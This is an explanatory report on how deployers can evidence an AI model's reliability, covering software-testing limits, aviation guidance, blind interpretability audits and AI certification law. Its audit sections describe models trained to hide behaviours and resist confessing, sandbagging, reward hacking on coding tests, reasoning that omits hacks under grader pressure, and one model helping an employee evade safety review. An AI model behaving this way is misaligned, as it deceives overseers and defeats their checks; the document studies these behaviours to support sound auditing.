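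So higher stakes can change the kind of evidence a deployer needs as well as the amount. Test results alone can support a claim if the tolerable failure rate is at least 3/n, where n is the number of trials the deployer can feasibly run. If the tolerable rate is lower, the deployer needs some other reason to trust the model, however good its test results are.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

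Engineers have tried to establish very low failure rates with less testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli examined the main ideas and found that none worked for flight software.

Engineers could record how a program improves as they remove its bugs, then extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years on average.

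Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, runs once a second, and fails independently of the others, the system's chance of failing is about one in 100 million per hour. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that chance could be as high as one in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Testing cannot rule out this tendency to fail together in a very reliable system either. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see one.

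Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely take in inputs. Flight control software takes in about ten inputs a second, so even a short flight gives it a huge number of chances to fail. If a system took in only one input a month, and a tester could run each trial in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. Many models that make decisions about people are closer to this case, because a computer can run millions of trial applications overnight. But it is difficult to know the right answer to each one, which Butler and Finelli also counted among the burdens of testing.

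Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They showed that if testers begin with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who believes after a year of testing that the program will run for a million years must base most of that belief on something other than the tests.

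The obvious other source of evidence is knowledge of the design. An engineer who has read the altitude warning program knows that it treats 400 feet and 300 feet in the same way, so one test can replace hundreds. This is the best argument for requiring developers to understand their software, but such knowledge does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from a system's structure, and thought that even all the evidence combined fell short. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli concluded that a choice between methods for the most critical software must rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning".

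Standards reflect this difficulty. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### When trials do not resemble use

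The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet, that each trial adds new information, that the system stays the same afterwards, and that the tester recognises a failure. All four assumptions are harder to meet with language models. Users can type anything, and what they type changes over time. A vendor may update the model, and a wrong answer may look convincing to the person marking it.

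In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small change in a question affects models' answers. They wrote 136 simple questions, many about pictures, and three close variants of each. One question was how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people who tried each original question had got it right. Each of 18 models then answered every version six times.

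The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all, their average success rate fell to 85.8 per cent. The stricter measure also widened the differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent, but on the stricter measure they scored 92.4 and 63.0 per cent. Refusals to answer accounted for about four points of that gap.

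These figures overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The pattern of failures is more useful to a tester. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have produced 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Repeating a question therefore adds much less information than asking a new one. Even if a model had answered every question correctly, the 136 groups of questions, counted as one trial each, could only show that its failure rate was below about 2 per cent.

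A tester also could not assume that a model would handle one version of a question because it had handled another. When one of the better models failed within a group, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. One test of the altitude warning can stand for many because an engineer can see that the program treats the cases alike. Nobody can be sure that a language model does so, even for questions that look the same to a person.

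A deployer can make its trials more like real use by limiting the model to the kinds of input the trials covered, such as payslips in known formats.

### What Europe's regulator asks of machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, uses the same approach for machine learning. It published Issue 02 of its guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024 and released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 was still a proposal in September, and neither issue is binding. In November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

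EASA (2026) described its four levels of AI to a conference of aviation regulators in September:

- Level 0: the system gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision.
- Level 1: it helps people gather information or make decisions.
- Level 2: it can decide and act automatically, under human oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

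These levels describe how much authority the system has, not how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot may still be critical to safety, so EASA also gives each system an assurance level like those in DO-178C. Both levels affect how much evidence EASA wants.

EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing code to requirements. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Suppose a network finds the runway in a camera image to guide a landing. The developer first defines the conditions the network must handle, such as types of runway, distances, weather and light, which EASA calls the operational design domain. The developer then collects images that represent the whole domain, keeps separate sets for training, tuning and final testing, and shows that the network works on images it has not seen and in all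 foreseeable conditions. The developer must also verify the version that will run on the aircraft's computer.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the new issue's opening chapters, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot tell which rule produced an output, but can tell whether the input fell within the tested conditions. Knowing these limits of use is a weaker substitute for traceability, because a network can still fail on an image well inside the domain.

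Issue 02 also has nine objectives for explaining a system to engineers, regulators and accident investigators. Three cover who needs an explanation, why they need it, and which methods will provide it, which might include highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the network. The other six require the system to indicate how confident it is, detect when its inputs, outputs or confidence leave the tested range, and record enough data for someone to reconstruct what happened. A developer could meet those six without knowing what any part of the network does. Pilots have separate needs, since a detailed account of the network would not help them during a landing.

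EASA admits that all this may not make a complex network transparent enough, so under Issue 02 it will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only in software at Level C or below, and networks trained without labels only at Level D. It says it will reconsider these limits as it gains experience.

The proposed Issue 03 would allow large language models, but strictly limit how critical their tasks could be. It would also lower the required assurance level by one for an AI system with what EASA calls a net safety benefit, meaning that it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. This partly answers the objection that people also die when a useful system is refused. The exception seems right, because a trial can be long enough to show that a system prevents common accidents but far too short to show that it will not cause a rare disaster.

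### Proofs about small networks

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how a network behaves for every input in a range, which testing cannot do. The best-known example involves 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that engineers built to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks take in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and recommend a turn or no turn.

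*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University, relies on the fact that each of these units either passes on its total or, if the total is negative, outputs zero. Once the program fixes which units pass on their totals, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can check. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, so the program splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It proved, for instance, that one network always recommends a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. It also found an input that broke another rule the researchers had hoped would hold, and it ran out of time on some of the others.

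Later programs can handle networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove something narrower. A typical proof shows that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular image will alter the network's answer. It does not show that the answer was right, or that the network will recognise the next image. Engineers can write the rule for a collision adviser using distances and angles, but nobody can define a runway exactly in pixels, and nobody has a formal definition of an accurate summary for checking a language model. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results.

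A proof of this kind requires access to the weights, but nobody has to understand what they mean. A deployer could therefore have very strong evidence about a model whose inner workings are still poorly understood, provided that the network is small and someone can state the rule precisely.

### What is left when nobody can read the network

For most networks, a developer who cannot supply enough evidence has to change what depends on the network. The simplest way is to use it where its errors do little harm. EASA told the September conference that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A model that drafts a maintenance schedule would qualify if an engineer checked the schedule line by line, but not if the engineer merely signed it.

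Where the network has to act in flight, EASA suggests monitoring its output and switching to a traditional backup when something looks wrong. For the runway network, a short conventional program could compare the position the network reports with the aircraft's other instruments. If they disagree by too much, the program discards the network's answer and the pilot lands without it. Engineers can read that program and hold it to the strictest objectives of DO-178C.

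Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on one landing in 10,000, and the check misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Together they would fail on one landing in 100 million, provided that the check does not fail for the same reasons as the network. But the check's miss rate is hard to establish, because a test of 30,000 landings would produce only about three errors for it to catch. The engineers would have to invent more errors and hope that they resembled real ones.

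A second AI model would make a poorer check than a conventional program. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often failed on the same version of a question, a problem long known in separately written programs. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although they made few mistakes on the other three.

A pilot can be the backup, but EASA warned the conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Some functions have no safe backup, and for these the regulator can refuse approval, as EASA does for now with networks at Levels A and B. Bank supervisors mostly leave that decision to the bank.

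Few deployers outside aviation face a target of one in a billion, but even a much looser target can require more trials than they can run. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose treatment for a rare condition and sees 300 such patients a year. After a year without an error, it can claim only that the model probably fails no more than one patient in 100. If an error could be fatal, that may not be good enough. The hospital could pool its results with other hospitals, or have a doctor choose a treatment before seeing the model's answer. If it can do neither, it has the same reason as EASA to rule out the model for those patients.

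## Blind audits of language models: what looking inside adds

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can record and alter the numbers inside it while it runs, although engineers cannot read it as they read flight software. Interpretability researchers have built many tools for this and test them in blind audits, in which an auditor searches for a flaw that someone else planted. The results matter because, under the Hand formula, due care requires a deployer to inspect a model's internal mechanism only if doing so would reveal enough flaws that cheaper checks miss. The figure used in the earlier invented example, a further 10 flaws caught in every 100, was only an assumption.

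### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests. A second team, which isn't told what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. The first team knows the answer, so it can count how often auditors succeed and compare auditors with different tools.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking (getting high marks in training without doing the task as intended) and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

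Four teams are too few to show which tools affected the outcome, and people cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors. An agent can repeat the same audit any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Tools for looking inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each unit in the network produces a number for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with the text, while the weights stay the same. Four kinds of white-box tool are common:

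- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. If it works, the information is present in the network, but it may have no effect on the output.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of "features" from a very large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor might then see that a feature for government regulation was active during an answer.
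- An *attribution graph* maps which features contributed to which others on the way to one particular output.
- *Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs. For example, researchers can take the difference between the activations for honest and dishonest replies, add it, and see how the model's answers change.

A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.

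### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

In a test published in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The researchers produced each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of training against confession. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method gave them evasive replies to imitate, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

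The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and change its instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It ended each audit by listing ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
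| Chat, plus continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuing a reply the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box methods. They put the model in an unusual situation, where its training against confessing may not apply. For each method, a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When Haiku had to write the prompts itself, the three methods did no better than chat alone.

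The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. After the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the harsher training, auditors with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than auditors who could only chat with the model.

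One reason is that a tool can distract an auditor. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's time. An auditor can also miss what its evidence means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

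Tools that look inside the model sometimes made a large difference. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the black-box tools each led to 15 successes on the same model.

These figures give a rough idea of what an internal inspection is worth. In the earlier example, at $100,000 per error, the inspection was worth paying for if it caught more than 4 additional flaws in every 100. An average gain of 6.7 points would exceed that threshold, but white-box tools achieved it on only one of the four groups of models. Sheshadri and colleagues also measured the gain over chat alone, whereas a deployer needs to know the gain over the best black-box methods, which is probably smaller.

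### When a model's explanation is missing or false

A tool that looks inside a model can seem useful only because the auditor questioned the model poorly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from the tool's real benefit by controlling what the model would say about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

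A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, and a third received no training in explanation. The rest learned to give false reasons, naming only facts that played no part in their decisions. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with additional evidence, and had to predict 90 others.

| Evidence for the auditor | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
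|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations as well | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching as well | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph as well | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. When they were missing or false, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. Plain gradients, a related method that calculates how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly, also helped. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups. They mostly revealed which facts the model had received, but the auditor needed to know which ones affected the decision.

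Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. Then, for an auditor that makes the best possible use of its evidence,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If I is 0.02 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation of itself is already complete and true, I is zero and looking inside adds nothing.

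*Pando* resembles a lender's problem more closely than *AuditBench* does, because a credit model also turns a list of facts into a decision. But it probably overstates what a lender would gain from looking inside its model. The auditor in *Pando* could not choose which cases to see, whereas a lender can change one fact at a time and run the model again. This gives much the same information as a gradient and doesn't require access to the weights. Relevance patching's lead also shrank as the auditor saw more decisions, and a lender has thousands. On the hardest rules, which used four facts, every auditor's accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent, not much better than guessing, whatever tools it had.

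### Written reasoning is not a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A bank that files this text as the reason for a decision may be recording the wrong reason, because the network generates the text one token at a time, like the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the answer. In *Pando*'s third group, the models' answers followed one rule while their fluent explanations described another.

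Developers can also cause this by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which pressure against reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during the run, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before.

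Someone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse. But the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end of the run, so the reasoning is worth reading, though an admission is more informative than silence. A bank should investigate if its loan agent writes that it refused someone because of their postcode. Even if the agent never mentions postcodes, the bank should change the postcode on some applications and see whether the decisions change.

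### Predicting what would change the answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used this idea to test explanations in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). Nobody can check an explanation directly when the true cause is unknown, but a good one should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

They began with real conversations instead of planted flaws. An AI investigator read a model's responses, picked out something unexpected, and ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each experiment it edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

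The researchers then gave a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or another tool that describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when another AI model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The weakness of *AuditBench*'s small auditor therefore cannot fully explain white-box tools' poor results.

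The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The output of the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their test therefore does not cover steering. They also studied only behaviours that can be explained by editing the prompt, which requires no internal tool. They argue that failure on these behaviours is still a bad sign for harder cases, where no such experiment is possible.

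The researchers also looked for signs that a model knows its own reasons better than an outsider could. They trained each of two small models to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and used the same kind of data to train it to predict changes in the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

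White-box tools had looked more useful in earlier auditing games than they did on real conversations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to see from inside the model. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word stands out when an auditor looks for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the conversation. But an ordinary part of the prompt caused Gemma's coding error, so nothing in the activations looked out of place. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that brief training on one behaviour may change a small, recognisable part of the network, while a flaw that develops over the whole of training could be spread more widely.

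In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find than ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but nobody had trained Gemma to hide its mistake about the code. A bank's loan agent is more likely to have an ordinary flaw than one it conceals. For ordinary flaws, *AuditBench* may underestimate what a patient questioner would find.

Researchers still need planted flaws, because nobody can calculate the share of natural flaws an audit missed without knowing how many there were. But the measured success rate depends heavily on how they plant the flaws. Averaged over the tools, *AuditBench*'s auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. A deployer cannot tell which group its own model resembles, or whether it resembles any of them. It would therefore be unwise to tell a court that the best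 tool's score, 58 per cent, is the chance that an audit would find any given flaw.

### Whether the limits will last

Most white-box tools are based on the belief that a network's individual units, or neurons, make little sense by themselves. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures into features, and studied those instead of individual neurons.

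In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A seemingly random mixture is often a concept that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

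The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's calculations about as compactly as a sparse autoencoder's features do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, so it does the same thing in two unrelated contexts.

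This weakens the case for treating the negative results as permanent. Sheshadri, Karvonen and their colleagues tested sparse autoencoders and other tools that read activations, but not auditors who studied neurons directly. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be mixed in the running total passed between a network's layers, but not in the neurons. Many current tools read that running total, where concepts may be harder to tell apart.

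However, a deployer could understand each part of a model without understanding the whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear job, someone explaining a single loan refusal would have to work out how a very large number of them combine. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

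Researchers do not agree on what makes a neuron "monosemantic". The term could mean that the neuron responds to only one kind of input, or that it plays only one part in the model's computation. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a neuron can meet one definition but not the other.

Early signs suggest that studying neurons can help an auditor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Black-box tests could easily miss this, because the model would answer as if it had forgotten.

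Those audits also concerned behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model. It would be more convincing if a tool that reads neurons improved predictions on Karvonen and colleagues' natural cases. Until then, the evidence supports Cammarata's claim that networks are easier to read than researchers thought, but it does not show that reading them is already a reliable way to find flaws. For now, a deployer can reasonably argue that nobody can usefully look inside its model, though that may soon change.

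### What developers do before release

Some developers already look inside their models before releasing them. Developers of large models often publish a system card, which describes the tests they have run. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that it had used interpretability tools on questions that no other method could settle. These included whether a model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, and whether it was thinking about how a grader would mark its work.

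Anthropic had good reason to ask, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, and its good results are then weak evidence of how it will behave for customers. If the model does not write down its suspicion, its activations may be the only sign of it. But nobody knew the right answers to these questions, so nobody could check how often the tools were wrong. Anthropic therefore presented most of its examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

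A claimant suing a developer could point out that a competitor uses tools to look inside its models before release, much as some tugs carried radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The developer could reply that radios reliably received forecasts, whereas these tools have a mixed record even in tests where the answer is known.

The argument is weaker against a hospital or bank that bought its model. Anthropic had the weights and its own interpretability researchers, and most deployers have neither. Custom among developers can support a more modest requirement that a deployer read the system card and find out whether the vendor looked for problems relevant to the deployer's intended use.

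### With only a vendor's interface

A deployer that reaches a model through a vendor's interface cannot use probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs or steering unless the vendor offers them. If the vendor offers only chat, the deployer also cannot use the best black-box tools in *AuditBench*, which involve feeding the model raw text, making it write the user's messages or writing the start of its replies. The 35.5 per cent figure for chat alone is therefore a better guide than 58 per cent to what such a deployer might achieve.

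A deployer can supplement ordinary chat by having a program hold many different conversations with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this with Petri, an open-source auditing program. Auditors given Petri's transcripts succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with chat alone, but they found different things. They identified the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 by chat alone. They identified a model that withheld information to protect animals 37 times, compared with 60 by chat alone. A deployer could run both audits separately and combine the findings. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so a bank would do better to write its own about loans.

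Karvonen and colleagues' experiments also need only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a bank could look into 500 strange decisions for $500 to $1,000, plus staff time to review the results. Some of the causes would be easy for a deployer to fix. One model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review and legal oversight because it had standing instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold", and it did not do so when the researchers removed that line. Deployers usually write these instructions themselves and can change them without understanding the network.

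The method works only after someone has noticed that a response is odd. If a loan agent refused one applicant who had recently changed jobs, the refusal would not look odd, and a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may never come up. An audit that only queried clinical models found nearly all the flaws planted in them, but those models took in 25 facts about each patient, while a language model can receive almost any text. A bank that has its loan agent accept only a standard form makes the agent more like the clinical models and its audit much more informative.

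The vendor could still answer some questions that the bank cannot investigate. The most useful question may be whether training ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because that would affect how much the bank could learn from the loan agent's stated reasons.

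## Proposals for certifying care: auditors, standards and legal presumptions

A deployer that has studied its model carefully may still have to prove that in court, and few judges can check the work. A certificate from an independent expert could help, but how much it helps depends on what the expert examined.

An auditor could check three things about the lender with the faulty credit model. The auditor could confirm that the lender followed a process, such as keeping a list of its models and reviewing each one every year. The auditor could also test whether the model predicted defaults as accurately for people who had recently changed jobs as for everyone else, or examine whether the lender's staff can predict what the model will do with a new application and explain why. A lender can pass any of these checks and fail the others. Most current schemes certify the process, a few certify test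 results, and none of the main ones certifies what the staff understand.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using a model. The Act covered models that heavily influenced important decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs, housing and health care. If the state's attorney general sued, the court had to presume that the deployer had used reasonable care, provided it had complied with the Act's other requirements, which were procedural. The attorney general could still win by proving otherwise.

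To earn the presumption, a deployer needed a risk management programme, which the state would judge partly against published frameworks such as NIST's. It had to assess each model's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. It also had to tell people when it used a model, give them reasons for a refusal, let them correct wrong data and usually let them appeal to a person.

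The yearly assessment had to cover the model's purpose and data, the metrics the deployer used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations. The Act set no minimum score on those metrics, so the presumption depended on following the required process. The presumption also concerned only discrimination against legally protected groups. People who have recently changed jobs are not such a group, so the Act would have covered the fault in the lender's model only if it fell more heavily on, for example, one race or sex.

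None of this took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the bill became law. The legislature tried twice to rewrite it but only postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026. A working group that the governor set up in October 2025 then drafted a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word.

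Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Removing the duty also removed the presumption. Deployers must still make disclosures and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

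The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November. So neither law was in force in early December 2026.

The state published interim draft rules in October and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

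Colorado repealed its special duty, but ordinary negligence law still applies to deployers there, without a presumption that they took reasonable care. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks and standards to show that they did.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

One relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international bodies published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Colorado's 2024 Act named it one of the frameworks a deployer could follow.

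An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body. The auditors first read the organisation's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. The auditors look for an AI policy, named people responsible for it, assessments of each system's risks and of its effects on people, training records, internal audits and reviews by senior management. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and the division of responsibility with suppliers. The organisation may leave some out if it explains why. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

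The auditors check whether the organisation has a procedure for validating its models and can show that it followed that procedure. They do not repeat the validation, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy. A hospital could in principle hold the certificate while its sepsis alert missed two thirds of cases, provided the hospital had recorded that result and somebody with authority had accepted it.

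Checking the process can still expose carelessness. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the London Whale model subject to action plans that nobody completed. An auditor who knew nothing about credit derivatives would have had a fair chance of noticing the unfinished plans by sampling the bank's records.

### Private verifiers with the state's approval

Fathom, an American nonprofit, wants certificates to carry more legal weight. It argues that courts decide what due care required only after someone is hurt, and that they leave the question to judges and juries who are not experts. A jury might have to decide whether a company chose sensible safety tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then, other companies could learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

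Fathom instead proposes independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state approves to check AI systems. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company would volunteer for certification to a "heightened standard of care" in one area of risk, such as children's safety, and receive some protection from liability in return.

An early draft of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813*. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. The draft did not mention deployers.

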